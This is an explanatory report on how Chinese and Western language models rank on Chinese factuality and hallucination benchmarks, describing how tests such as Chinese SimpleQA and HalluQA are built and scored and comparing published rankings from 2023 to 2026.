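# How Chinese and Western language models rank on Chinese factuality benchmarks

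## What Chinese factuality tests ask and how they score answers

A factuality benchmark is a fixed list of questions with known answers. Researchers put the questions to a language model and count how often it answers correctly, declines to answer or makes something up. Most of these benchmarks are in English. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released the best known, SimpleQA, in late 2024, and researchers at the Chinese e-commerce group Alibaba released a Chinese counterpart that November. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) still finds hallucination tests concentrated on English, and names HalluQA and C-FAITH as Chinese exceptions.

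Developers and researchers use the Chinese tests to rank both Chinese and Western models. In this report, "Chinese" models come from developers based in China, and "Western" models from developers based in the United States or Europe. The labels refer only to where the developer is based, since all of these models will answer questions in either Chinese or English.

The Chinese developers that appear most often are Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek (models under its own name, up to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026)), ByteDance (Doubao), Zhipu AI (GLM), Baidu (ERNIE, called Wenxin in Chinese) and Moonshot AI (Kimi, earlier moonshot-v1). Some rankings also include Tencent's Hunyuan, StepFun's Step, 01.AI's Yi, Baichuan and Shanghai AI Laboratory's InternLM. The Western developers are OpenAI (GPT, and "reasoning" models such as o1-preview, which work through intermediate steps before answering), Anthropic (Claude),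 Google (Gemini), Meta (Llama), xAI (Grok) and the French company Mistral. *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models* (2026), a study of questions on traditional Chinese culture, used six Chinese and four American models from much the same group. A suffix like the 72B in Qwen2.5-72B gives a model's size in billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training.

### Why a model states falsehoods fluently

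Hallucination is the usual word for a fluent statement by a model that is false or that contradicts the text or instruction the model was given. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because the birthday is in autumn.

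Their explanation starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns the statistical patterns of a very large body of text. Spelling follows patterns, so models rarely misspell. A birthday follows none. If the training text mentions it once or never, nothing else in the language helps to recover it, and many dates look about equally plausible. The paper makes this precise by way of an easier task, sorting a half-and-half mixture of true and false statements. Any language model can do the sorting, if one accepts as true whatever it gives a high enough probability, and its errors in the two tasks are linked:

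$$\text{rate of false output} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{rate of sorting errors}$$

Birthdays follow no pattern, so if 20% of those in the training text appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if all of that text is true.

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that models often guess anyway because of how benchmarks score answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for admitting ignorance, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. On their account, what a model hallucinates about depends partly on what was rare in its training text, and a minor Chinese poet may be rare in one company's training text but common in another's.

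In *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 37 Chinese and American models at the University of Hong Kong and scored two types of hallucination separately. HKU Business School's announcement of the results, *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models*, defines a factual hallucination as output that conflicts with the real world, and a "faithful" hallucination as output that breaks the user's instructions or contradicts the supplied text. One test question includes a complaint about an iPhone used in 2000 and asks for something better. There was no iPhone in 2000, so a model that recommends the next version has committed a factual hallucination. Another question asks for a short essay containing the word "trees" exactly three times. Using the word a fourth time is a faithful hallucination, which more knowledge about the world would not have prevented.

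### What the questions look like

*Chinese SimpleQA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) follows OpenAI's approach of asking short questions with one undisputed answer that will not change over time and that someone could have found by the end of 2023. It excludes "In what year did Zhu Qizhen ascend to the throne?" because the Ming emperor did so twice, in 1435 and 1457. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from texts such as Wikipedia articles. The researchers discarded those that four strong models all answered correctly, and further checks by machine and human annotators left 3,000. Only 323 of these fall under the heading "Chinese Culture". The other headings, including natural science, engineering and society, are not specific to China, though individual questions under them may be.

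HalluQA is an older test, introduced by Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2023) in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Chinese Large Language Models*. It has 244 misleading questions and 206 on plain knowledge. The misleading questions mainly test whether a model repeats something that people often write. For example, "What tree is on the moon?" invites the answer "osmanthus", from Chinese legend, when the right answer is that nobody has found plants there. Another, "Which is faster, SF Express or Dongfeng Express?", compares a real courier with one that does not exist. The knowledge questions test for gaps in a model's knowledge, such as what set off the Battle of Yiling (the death of the general Guan Yu).

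*Chinese SafetyQA* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tests safety, defined as knowledge of Chinese law, policy and ethics, and excludes political and ideological material. Each question has a short-answer and a multiple-choice version. *C-FAITH* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains about 60,000 items, which Alibaba's Qwen-2-72B model generated from 1,399 documents in Chinese online encyclopaedias. Each item is labelled with the error it is meant to provoke, such as a wrong date or an invented reference.

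Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe KoLasSimpleQA in *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering*. Unlike the other tests, it has questions written in nine languages, each translated into English and sorted by how widely known the fact is. A question counts as language-specific if its Wikipedia entry exists in only one language, and as general if its entry is among those with the most versions in other languages. The Chinese set has 127 general questions, such as "What is the capital city of the Lombardy region?", and 96 specific ones, such as "Which Cantonese opera singer did Wu Qianfeng apprentice under?"

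| Test | Year | Maker | Size | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalluQA | 2023 | Cheng and colleagues, Fudan University and Shanghai AI Laboratory | 450 questions | Open answers to misleading and knowledge questions |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 2024 | He and colleagues, Alibaba | 3,000 questions | Short factual answers |
| Chinese SafetyQA | 2024 | Tan and colleagues, Alibaba and China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | 2,000 questions, each in two formats | Short answers and multiple choice on law, policy and ethics |
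| C-FAITH | 2025 | Zhang and colleagues, Peking University | 60,702 items | Open answers, single choice, true or false |
| KoLasSimpleQA | 2025 | Jiang and colleagues, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Peking University and others | 2,147 questions, 223 of them in Chinese | Short answers on general and language-specific facts |
| Hong Kong University test | 2025 | HKU Business School | Five types of task | Finding facts, spotting false or contradictory premises, following instructions, keeping to a text |

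The English benchmark used for comparison is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions after finding wrong answers and heavy repetition, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded.

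These tests rarely assess long answers. *MAD-Fact* (2025) reports a severe shortage of Chinese benchmarks for them, and Wei and colleagues do not settle whether a model that is accurate in short answers is also accurate in long ones.

### Grades and scores

SimpleQA and the Chinese tests modelled on it grade each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, if the question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina in the 2022 men's World Cup, "Wout Weghorst" is correct, even with added detail, as long as the detail does not contradict it. "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect. So is "Wout Weghorst and I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure", because hedging does not cancel a contradiction. A reply that neither contains the reference answer nor contradicts it, such as "I don't know", counts as not attempted.

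Let C, N and I be the percentages of correct, not attempted and incorrect answers, so that C + N + I = 100. The share correct given attempted, A, leaves out the questions that the model declined:

$$A = 100 \times \frac{C}{C + I}$$

The F-score combines C and A in a harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays nearer to the lower of two numbers:

$$F = \frac{2 \times C \times A}{C + A} = \frac{200 \times C}{200 - N}$$

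In He and colleagues' results for Chinese SimpleQA, OpenAI's o1-preview answered 63.8% of the questions correctly and did not attempt 12.2%, which leaves 24.0% incorrect. It attempted 87.8% of the questions, so its "correct given attempted" score is 72.7% (63.8 / 87.8). Its F-score is 200 × 63.8 / 187.8, or 67.9.

By the shorter form of the formula, o1-preview's F-score would have risen by about four points, to 71.8, if it had declined another 10% of the questions instead of answering them wrongly. Answering them correctly would have raised it by almost eleven. A model can therefore often score higher by guessing than by declining. Wei and colleagues concede that a model does better to guess whenever it is at least 50% sure. By the formula, the threshold is even lower, at half the model's current F-score, so o1-preview would gain on average from any guess with more than a 34% chance of being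 right. Wei and colleagues mention an alternative that avoids this problem, a fixed penalty for each wrong answer, but someone has to choose the penalty. Chinese SimpleQA, Chinese SafetyQA and KoLasSimpleQA all kept the F-score.

A plain count of correct answers would reward guessing more strongly than the F-score does. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a company article about the same research, compares two OpenAI models on the English SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answers 24% of the questions correctly, gets 75% wrong and declines 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answers 22% correctly, gets 26% wrong and declines 52%. The count of correct answers puts o4-mini slightly ahead, but the formula above gives it an F-score of about 24, compared with about 30 for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

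The other tests score answers differently. HalluQA reports the percentage of answers free of hallucination and counts a refusal as a hallucination unless the question has no answer, so it penalizes a cautious model for refusals that would protect its score on Chinese SimpleQA. C-FAITH reports the hallucination rate itself, so lower numbers are better. The Hong Kong test gives a factual and a faithful score out of 100, and its final scores match the average of the two, so half of a model's result comes from tasks that need no outside facts. Because of these differences, scores are hardly comparable across tests. Only the order of models within each test can be compared, with some caution.

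### The judge model

Each new model produces thousands of free-text answers, so a language model, called the judge, grades them instead of people. It receives the question, the reference answer and the answer to be graded, along with definitions and examples of each grade, and returns a single label. The judge only has to check whether the two answers agree, so it can grade questions it would get wrong itself.

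Wei and colleagues checked 300 SimpleQA answers graded by a ChatGPT model, 100 from each grade, and disagreed with two of the grades. HalluQA's longer answers are harder to grade. GPT-4's grades matched those of human graders about 93% of the time, and using a vote of five GPT-4 grades per answer hardly improved the match.

Judges also vary between publications. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) grades Chinese SimpleQA with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and shows the tested model five sample questions first. *CNeo-Bench* (2026), a test of newly coined Chinese words, uses Alibaba's Qwen3-235B as judge. Scores on the same benchmark may therefore come from different set-ups, and a judge's errors can change the order of models with similar scores. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because a program can match the chosen letter.

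### A strong model, or a model strong in Chinese

A Chinese model that beats a Western one by five points on Chinese SimpleQA may be more accurate on factual questions in general, or only on those asked in Chinese. The only way to tell is to test both models in a second language as well. If the Chinese model is more accurate in general, it should lead by about as much on an English test.

The home-language advantage is Chinese models' lead over Western models in Chinese minus their lead in English. A Chinese model that is 5 points ahead in Chinese and 10 behind in English has an advantage of 15 points. One that is 5 points ahead in both languages has no advantage, however high it ranks. A model that trails in both languages can still have an advantage. If it is 3 points behind in Chinese and 12 behind in English, its advantage is 9 points.

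If the English test is harder for everyone, the subtraction removes much of that difference because both models take both tests, but it cannot remove a difference in subject. SimpleQA and Chinese SimpleQA contain different questions, so the language and the facts change together, and a Chinese model's gain might come from handling Chinese better or from having been trained on more text about China. These explanations could be tested separately by asking for the capital of Lombardy in both Chinese and English, which changes only the language, and by asking in Chinese about Lombardy and then about Wu Qianfeng's teacher, which changes only the fact.

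## Rankings on Chinese SimpleQA from 2024 to 2026

Developers such as DeepSeek, MiniMax and StepFun quote Chinese SimpleQA scores when they release a model, so readers can follow the ranking from November 2024 to April 2026. In November 2024, He and colleagues tested 41 models themselves, with the same instructions and the same judge for each, but most later scores come from companies presenting a new model. These companies compare their model with a few rivals and seem to copy some of the rivals' scores from earlier publications.

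### How the researchers built the test

He and colleagues started with articles from Wikipedia and Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopaedia, and filtered out those with little information. They had a language model turn the rest into 10,000 question-and-answer pairs, guided by sample questions they had written for each topic. Another model checked every pair against the rules for a good question and suggested changes to those that failed, which then went back for rewriting.

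The rules exclude questions with disputed answers, such as "Who is the author of *Dream of the Red Chamber*?", because opinions differ about who wrote the novel.

Automatic checks removed 2,840 of the pairs. A language model deleted questions that broke the rules or did not fit their topic. A program then searched Google and Bing for the remaining questions and deleted any whose results gave contradictory answers. The researchers also compared the new questions with a database of existing ones and reworded close matches, so that a model could not score just by having memorized a question.

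Another 3,690 pairs were removed as too easy because every model in a small group answered them correctly. The paper by He and colleagues describes this group differently in its two versions. In the first, from November 2024, the group consists of GPT-4o, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and GLM-4-Plus, all strong models at the time. In the version for the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), two much weaker models, DeepSeek-7B and Baichuan2-7B, replace GLM-4-Plus. The versions also differ on whether the easy questions were removed before or after the automatic checks.

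The number of easy questions and the models' final scores are the same in both versions, so the test evidently did not change and one of the descriptions must be wrong. The earlier description is more plausible. Baichuan2-7B answered only 12.5% of the final questions correctly, and if a question had counted as easy only when Baichuan2-7B also got it right, the researchers would probably have removed far fewer than 3,690. The discrepancy matters because the choice of models for this step can shift the ranking.

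People then checked the remaining 3,470 or so pairs. Two annotators independently reviewed each question, and the researchers dropped it if either thought it broke the rules. Both annotators then searched authoritative sources for the answer and had to supply at least two links each. If their answers differed, a third annotator decided. The researchers kept a question only if this human answer fully agreed with the one the language model had written, so they discarded questions with wrong reference answers instead of correcting them. Roughly 470 pairs failed at this stage, about one in seven of those that had passed every automatic check. This suggests that tests built without human checking contain many faulty questions.

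The 3,000 questions that remained cover 99 subtopics under six headings:

| Topic | Questions |
|---|---|
| Humanities | 623 |
| Life, Art and Culture | 602 |
| Natural Science | 529 |
| Engineering, Technology and Applied Sciences | 473 |
| Society | 450 |
| Chinese Culture | 323 |

The Chinese SimpleQA website lists some questions that GPT-4o got wrong. GPT-4o named the Yugur as the ethnic minority that celebrates the Westward Migration Festival, but the correct answer is the Xibe. It gave the fifteenth decimal place of pi as 9 instead of 3. It also failed to identify what the code U6 stands for in the fifth edition of the Chinese Library Classification, which is water transport. The benchmark categorizes this last question as natural science, although people outside China rarely need to know the answer.

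### The ranking of November 2024

Of the 41 models, He and colleagues list 17 as closed, meaning outsiders can use them only through the developer's service, and 24 as open, meaning anyone can download them. Every model received the same prompt format and ran with its developer's default settings. GPT-4o graded the answers, and smaller judge models gave very similar grades.

| Rank | Model | Developer | Correct (%) | Not attempted (%) | Incorrect (%) | F-score |
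|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | o1-preview | OpenAI | 63.8 | 12.2 | 24.0 | 67.9 |
| 2 | Doubao-pro-32k | ByteDance | 61.9 | 10.3 | 27.8 | 65.3 |
| 3 | GLM-4-Plus | Zhipu AI | 58.7 | 7.4 | 33.9 | 60.9 |
| 4 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 59.3 | 1.4 | 39.3 | 59.7 |
| 5 | Qwen-Max | Alibaba | 54.1 | 11.3 | 34.6 | 57.4 |
| 6 | Gemini-1.5-pro | Google | 54.4 | 8.0 | 37.6 | 56.7 |
| 7 | DeepSeek-V2.5 | DeepSeek | 54.1 | 5.9 | 40.0 | 55.7 |
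| 8 | Claude-3.5-Sonnet | Anthropic | 46.2 | 27.4 | 26.4 | 53.5 |

All of these models are now obsolete, but the table shows how the two groups compared at the start. The top eight were evenly split between Chinese and Western models. An American model came first, and the next two were Chinese.

Below the top places, Western models did less well against Chinese ones. Three more Chinese models, 01.AI's Yi-Large (51.5), Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B (50.2) and Moonshot's moonshot-v1-8k (50.1), finished ahead of OpenAI's older GPT-4-turbo (49.1) and GPT-4 (47.4). The larger of the two Llama models, with 70 billion parameters, scored 40.2, ten points less than Qwen2.5-72B, which is nearly the same size. Mistral's best result was 27.6, about the same as Alibaba's much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. OpenAI's first place was not typical of Western developers, and among models that anyone could download, the Chinese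 ones were clearly ahead. He and colleagues did not test Meta's largest model, Llama-3.1-405B, which would have narrowed that lead.

Small differences in the ranking mean little. With 3,000 questions, a score near 60% has a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points in either direction, because a model would score slightly higher or lower on another 3,000 similar questions. The share of questions o1-preview answered correctly was only 1.9 points higher than Doubao-pro-32k's, so its lead was not secure.

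The ranking also depends on the measure. GLM-4-Plus beat GPT-4o on F-score but answered slightly fewer questions correctly. Claude-3.5-Sonnet, which declined more than a quarter of the questions, ranked eighth by F-score but eleventh by correct answers. DeepSeek's later reports give only the share of correct answers, so they are best compared with the 2024 results in the table's "Correct" column.

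o1-preview scored higher than Doubao-pro-32k in every topic except Chinese Culture. Its lead was about nine points in Society and in Life, Art and Culture, but only half a point in Humanities. On some subtopics, He and colleagues also compared o1-preview with seven Chinese models. The Chinese models were well behind in computer science and medicine but much closer in economics and education, and some of them did better than o1-preview in education.

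The ACL version of the paper, which He and colleagues published in July 2025, adds only one model, Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. Its F-score of 42.3 would have put it 18th. The leaderboard on the project's website lists only the original 41 models. The available scores for newer models come from developers.

### Developers' own scores

DeepSeek published one of the first such scores a month after the original ranking. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek-V3 answered 64.8% of the questions correctly, a point above o1-preview's earlier score. DeepSeek did not include o1-preview in its comparison. GPT-4o scored highest among the other models it included, at 59.3%.

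In January 2025 another Chinese company, MiniMax, reported an even higher score for its own model. In *MiniMax-01* (2025), MiniMax-Text-01 comes first with 67.4, followed by DeepSeek-V3 with 64.8 and a newer version of GPT-4o with 64.6. MiniMax credits its model's broader knowledge "under Chinese culture", although only about a tenth of the test's questions are on that topic.

Several models appear in more than one of these publications, so their scores can serve as a check on how comparable the publications are:

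| Model | He and colleagues, November 2024 (% correct) | DeepSeek, December 2024 (% correct) | MiniMax, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-Text-01 | – | – | 67.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | – | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4o (version varies) | 59.3 | 59.3 | 64.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | – | – | 63.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.4 | – | 59.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.2 | 51.3 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | – | 50.4 | 54.7 |
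| Qwen2.5-72B | 48.4 | 48.4 | 52.2 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a different score in each of the three rankings. He et al. may have tested an earlier version, but DeepSeek and MiniMax both used the version of 22 October 2024, and their scores still differ by 5.5 points. Most neighbouring models in each ranking are separated by less than that.

DeepSeek's scores for GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and its own older model, DeepSeek-V2.5 (54.1%), however, match those of He and colleagues to the decimal. Three exact matches would be surprising in a fresh run, so DeepSeek probably copied these scores and ran only the remaining models itself. Combining copied and new scores is less of a problem because DeepSeek used the original prompts and procedure.

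MiniMax's table combines results that others had already reported with MiniMax's own tests of the remaining models, and this mixture is harder to defend. MiniMax told the models it tested to reason step by step before answering, and it does not specify in the table whether the scores are percentages of correct answers or F-scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5-72B scored 3.8 to 5.5 points higher in MiniMax's table than in DeepSeek's. DeepSeek-V3 has the same score in both, so MiniMax presumably copied it.

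If DeepSeek-V3 had also gained at least 3.8 points from MiniMax's set-up, it would have scored at least 68.6 and beaten MiniMax-Text-01. MiniMax-Text-01 may therefore rank first because its score came from MiniMax's own run while DeepSeek-V3's came from somebody else's.

The lead of Chinese models over Western ones is just as uncertain. DeepSeek-V3 is 5.5 points ahead of the best Western model in DeepSeek's table but only 0.2 points ahead in MiniMax's, although its own score is the same in both. Part of the change is real, since MiniMax tested a newer version of GPT-4o. The rest may come from differences in test set-up, but separating the two effects would require running both versions of GPT-4o under the same conditions.

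For the models that followed, LLM Stats' *CSimpleQA* gives a partial picture. LLM Stats is a website that collects benchmark scores. Its ranking for this test contains seven models, and all seven scores come from the models' own developers, without independent verification:

| Rank | Developer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion |
| 2 | Alibaba | 235 billion |
| 3 | Alibaba | 236 billion |
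| 4 | DeepSeek | 284 billion |
| 5 | Moonshot AI | 1 trillion |
| 6 | Moonshot AI | 1 trillion |
| 7 | DeepSeek | 671 billion |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro leads with 84.4%, and the seven models average 78.8%. The other two DeepSeek models match the sizes of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for which DeepSeek reports 78.9%, and DeepSeek-V3, which scores 64.8%. If these are the models and scores used, the Moonshot models must fall between 64.8% and 78.9%, and the two Alibaba models must average about 83% or higher, up from 48.4% for Qwen2.5-72B.

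All seven models are Chinese, but the list includes only models whose developers published a score. A Western model in DeepSeek's own comparison scored higher than all seven.

### DeepSeek's comparison of April 2026

*DeepSeek-V4* compares DeepSeek's largest model with three Western and two Chinese rivals. The score is the share of questions a model answers correctly in a single attempt. All six models reasoned before answering, most at or near their highest reasoning setting.

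| Rank | Model | Developer | Reasoning setting | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | High | 85.9 |
| 2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | Max | 84.4 |
| 3 | GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | xHigh | 76.8 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Max | 76.4 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | Thinking | 75.9 |
| 6 | GLM-5.1 | Zhipu AI | Thinking | 75.0 |

The six models form two groups. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are only 1.5 points apart, a difference close to what chance alone could produce. The other four score at least 7.6 points lower and lie within 1.8 points of each other, so their order means very little. Each group is half Chinese and half Western. The three Western models average 79.7% and the three Chinese models 78.4%, so the overall score alone does not indicate where a model's developer is based.

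This is still a comparison by one of the competitors. DeepSeek describes querying the other companies' models through their online services, which is better than collecting scores from different publications, although it may have done some of that too. Gemini's first place is fairly credible because DeepSeek has little reason to exaggerate a rival's lead over its own model. DeepSeek's margin over the four models below it deserves more caution, since DeepSeek knows best how to get good results from its own model.

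DeepSeek-V4-Pro also ranks second because of its "Max" setting, which allows the most reasoning. On the "High" setting it scores 77.7%, less than a point above GPT-5.4. The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores 78.9% on "Max" and would have ranked third if DeepSeek had included it in the main comparison.

The best scores have risen by about 22 points since November 2024, but the gap between the best Western and the best Chinese model has hardly changed. OpenAI's model led ByteDance's by 1.9 points in 2024 (63.8% to 61.9%), and Google's led DeepSeek's by 1.5 points in 2026 (85.9% to 84.4%).

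Six developers appear in both rankings, which makes it possible to see how far each has come:

| Developer | Best model in November 2024 (% correct) | Model in April 2026 (% correct) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 54.4 | 85.9 | 31.5 |
| DeepSeek | 54.1 | 84.4 | 30.3 |
| Anthropic | 46.2 | 76.4 | 30.2 |
| Moonshot AI | 48.7 | 75.9 | 27.2 |
| Zhipu AI | 58.7 | 75.0 | 16.3 |
| OpenAI | 63.8 | 76.8 | 13.0 |

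As the scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed, a different set-up can change a score by five points or more, so the exact gains are unreliable, but the differences between them are large enough to be informative. Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic gained about 30 points each, while Zhipu AI and OpenAI, which had started highest, gained about half as much or less. Both groups include Chinese and Western companies, and neither side has gained a clear lead over the other on this test.

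DeepSeek's comparison does not include GPT-6, Gemini 4, Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3 or Qwen4-Max, so it shows the ranking as of spring 2026, not the current one. It also includes no models from Alibaba, ByteDance or Baidu. Alibaba's absence matters most because two of its models come just behind DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the LLM Stats ranking.

### The same kind of test with pictures

Western models did better when the questions were about pictures. *ChineseSimpleVQA* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), another Alibaba project, tested 35 models with 2,200 Chinese questions about 1,100 images, most of which came from the Chinese edition of Wikipedia's "Picture of the Day". Each image has two questions. For a picture of a chestnut, the model first has to name what it sees and then, in a separate question that does not mention chestnuts, say which family the plant belongs to. On the second type of question,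 which tests knowledge, o1-preview led with an F-score of 71.1, followed by Gemini-1.5-pro (67.0), Gemini-2.0-flash (66.5) and the newer of two Claude 3.5 Sonnet versions (65.6). The top seven models were all Western. The best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen-VL-max, came eighth with 57.6, followed by ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-vision-pro with 56.1. Part of the gap seems to come from differences in recognizing the pictures rather than in knowledge. On the questions that only required naming what was in the picture, GPT-4o scored 80.4 and Doubao-1.5-vision-pro 53.2.

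Doubao did better on a similar test, *SimpleVQA* (2025). On its Chinese questions, Doubao-vision-pro-128k came second with an F-score of 53.6, behind Gemini-2.0-flash (56.3) but ahead of GPT-4o (50.1) and Claude-3.5-Sonnet (49.3). Gu and colleagues had placed a Doubao-vision-pro model well below all three Western models. The choice of pictures may explain some of the difference, since *SimpleVQA* has a category for Chinese history and culture, in which Doubao-vision-pro-128k scored highest of the four.

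## Rankings on tests that use misleading questions and source texts

Chinese SimpleQA has no deliberately misleading questions. Other Chinese tests build a false premise or a popular misconception into the question, and some test whether the model keeps to a supplied text. The best Western models lead the best Chinese models on most of these tests, sometimes by more than ten points, although the two groups are about level on short recall questions.

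### Knowing a fact and rejecting a false premise

One question in the Hong Kong University test asks which line comes before "Alone, a stranger in a foreign land", a famous verse by the Tang poet Wang Wei. No line does, because the verse opens the poem. *警惕 AI“信口开河”*, the full Chinese report on the test, includes a typical wrong answer, in which the model names the poet and the poem correctly but gives the earlier line as "On every festive occasion, my longing for my family deepens", which is actually the second line. The model evidently had the poem in its training data and would probably have done well on a plain question about who wrote it, but it failed here because it answered as though an earlier line existed.

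*MultiHoax* (2025), a set of harder false-premise questions, makes the same distinction, because the model has to notice and reject the premise instead of simply answering. But a model that has never come across the poem cannot tell that the premise is false. *CANDY* (2025) tested 19 models on about 20,000 items from Chinese websites that debunk rumours, and the models had particular trouble with items they could not have seen in training. A wrong answer to a misleading question may therefore come from missing knowledge or from a failure to use it.

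### HalluQA in 2023

The oldest of these rankings, on HalluQA, separates the two abilities best. Cheng and colleagues designed the benchmark's 450 questions to make particular models answer incorrectly. For 175 "misleading" questions, they asked GLM-130B, a Chinese model, each candidate question five times and kept it if the model repeated the falsehood in three of the five answers. Another 69 "misleading-hard" questions were designed to make ChatGPT fail, and build on puzzles that were popular on the Chinese internet for confusing chatbots. One asks whether it is all right to wish your grandfather "a life of a hundred years" at his hundredth birthday party.

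Ten graduate students wrote the knowledge questions. A question qualified only if ChatGPT and Puyu, an unreleased Chinese model, both got it wrong at least three times out of five. About 1,000 qualified, and an expert reduced them to 206.

Cheng and colleagues tested 24 models, 22 of them Chinese, with GPT-4 as judge. The results published with *HalluQA* include these percentages of answers free of hallucination:

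| Model | Retrieval | Misleading | Misleading-hard | Knowledge | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-Bot | Yes | 70.9 | 46.4 | 75.7 | 69.3 |
| Baichuan2-53B | Yes | 59.4 | 43.5 | 84.0 | 68.2 |
| ChatGLM-Pro | Yes | 64.0 | 34.8 | 68.0 | 61.3 |
| SparkDesk | Yes | 59.4 | 27.5 | 71.4 | 60.0 |
| abab5.5-chat (MiniMax) | No | 60.6 | 39.1 | 57.8 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4 | No | 76.0 | 58.0 | 32.0 | 53.1 |
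| Qwen-14B-chat | No | 75.4 | 23.2 | 30.6 | 46.9 |
| GPT-3.5 (ChatGPT) | No | 66.3 | 30.4 | 19.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen-7B-chat | No | 55.4 | 14.5 | 17.5 | 31.8 |

Chinese chatbots that used retrieval, reading search results before answering, took the first four places. GPT-4 came sixth and ChatGPT tenth. Neither had retrieval, and both fell behind mainly on the knowledge questions, where search helps most.

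On the misleading questions, GPT-4 ranked first of 24 models in both the ordinary and the hard set. Across both sets, it avoided hallucination in 70.9% of its answers, compared with 63.9% for ERNIE-Bot, 60.7% for Qwen-14B-chat and 56.1% for ChatGPT, which moves up from tenth place to fourth. With only 244 questions, each figure has a margin of error of about six points, so GPT-4's lead over ERNIE-Bot could be due to chance. Even so, GPT-4 did at least as well without search as the best model with it.

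GPT-4 scored only 32.0% on the knowledge questions, slightly below the 32.5% of Baichuan2-7B-chat, a small open model. This is partly because the students kept only questions that ChatGPT got wrong, and GPT-4, which comes from the same developer, probably has some of the same gaps. They also used Puyu as a filter, but it does not appear in the ranking. The selection therefore worked against OpenAI's models more than against their Chinese competitors.

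HalluQA also includes seven pairs of models in which one is freshly pretrained and the other is the same model after further training as a chat assistant. The chat version did better on the ordinary misleading questions in all seven pairs, often by a huge margin. On knowledge questions it did worse in five of them:

| Model | Misleading, before and after chat training | Knowledge, before and after chat training |
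|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2-7B | 8.0 → 54.9 | 41.3 → 32.5 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 23.4 → 61.7 | 45.6 → 32.0 |
| Xverse-13B | 18.9 → 65.1 | 32.5 → 22.3 |
| Qwen-14B | 54.9 → 75.4 | 24.8 → 30.6 |

The two scores moved in opposite directions for most of these models, so resisting a false premise depends on more than knowledge. A developer can improve one score without improving the other, and a ranking based on one is a poor guide to the other.

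HalluQA's ranking is now mainly of historical interest. All of these models are long obsolete, and *MultiHoax* notes that recent models handle simple false-premise questions easily.

### The Hong Kong University test of 2025

The study that HKU Business School released in September 2025 covers 37 models, 23 Chinese and 14 American. Its factual part has three kinds of task:

- **Finding facts.** One question asks on which day of the week the 2020 Spring Festival fell. It was a Saturday, but one model put the festival on the wrong date and answered Tuesday. Another asks the model to add three references to a paragraph about consumer privacy, and a typical wrong answer contains three papers that do not exist.
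- **Spotting false facts.** The model has to say whether it agrees with Einstein that quantum mechanics is "the devil's mathematics". Einstein never said this.
- **Spotting contradictory premises.** The question about Wang Wei's poem belongs here. So does one about a painting by Chardin, which asks whether the child in the pink hat on the high stool is the son or the daughter. The child in the pink hat is sitting on a low stool.

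In the first of the two faithful tasks, the model follows an exact instruction, such as describing the sky without using the word "sky". In the second, it judges statements against a text. One example is the statement that excavated gold and silver objects are more valuable than the written records about them. The text discusses the value of the objects but doesn't compare it with the value of the records, so the statement is wrong.

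Most questions earn full marks or nothing, but where an answer involves several references, each correct one earns part of the marks. Jiang and colleagues convert the results to a scale of 0 to 100. They do not state how many questions they asked or whether the models could search the web. All 37 faithful scores are multiples of 4, which is what 25 equally weighted questions would produce. The factual scores do not follow this pattern because of the part marks. If there were 25 questions, each was worth four points, and a model that scored 80 could easily have scored 65 or 95 on another set of similar questions.

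The 37 models come from 19 developers. This table uses the scores published by HKU Business School and shows each developer's best model on the factual tasks:

| Model | Developer | Group | Factual | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus (Thinking) | Anthropic | Western | 73 | 92 |
| GPT-5 (Thinking) | OpenAI | Western | 72 | 100 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | Western | 71 | 80 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro (Thinking) | ByteDance | Chinese | 60 | 84 |
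| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | Western | 57 | 84 |
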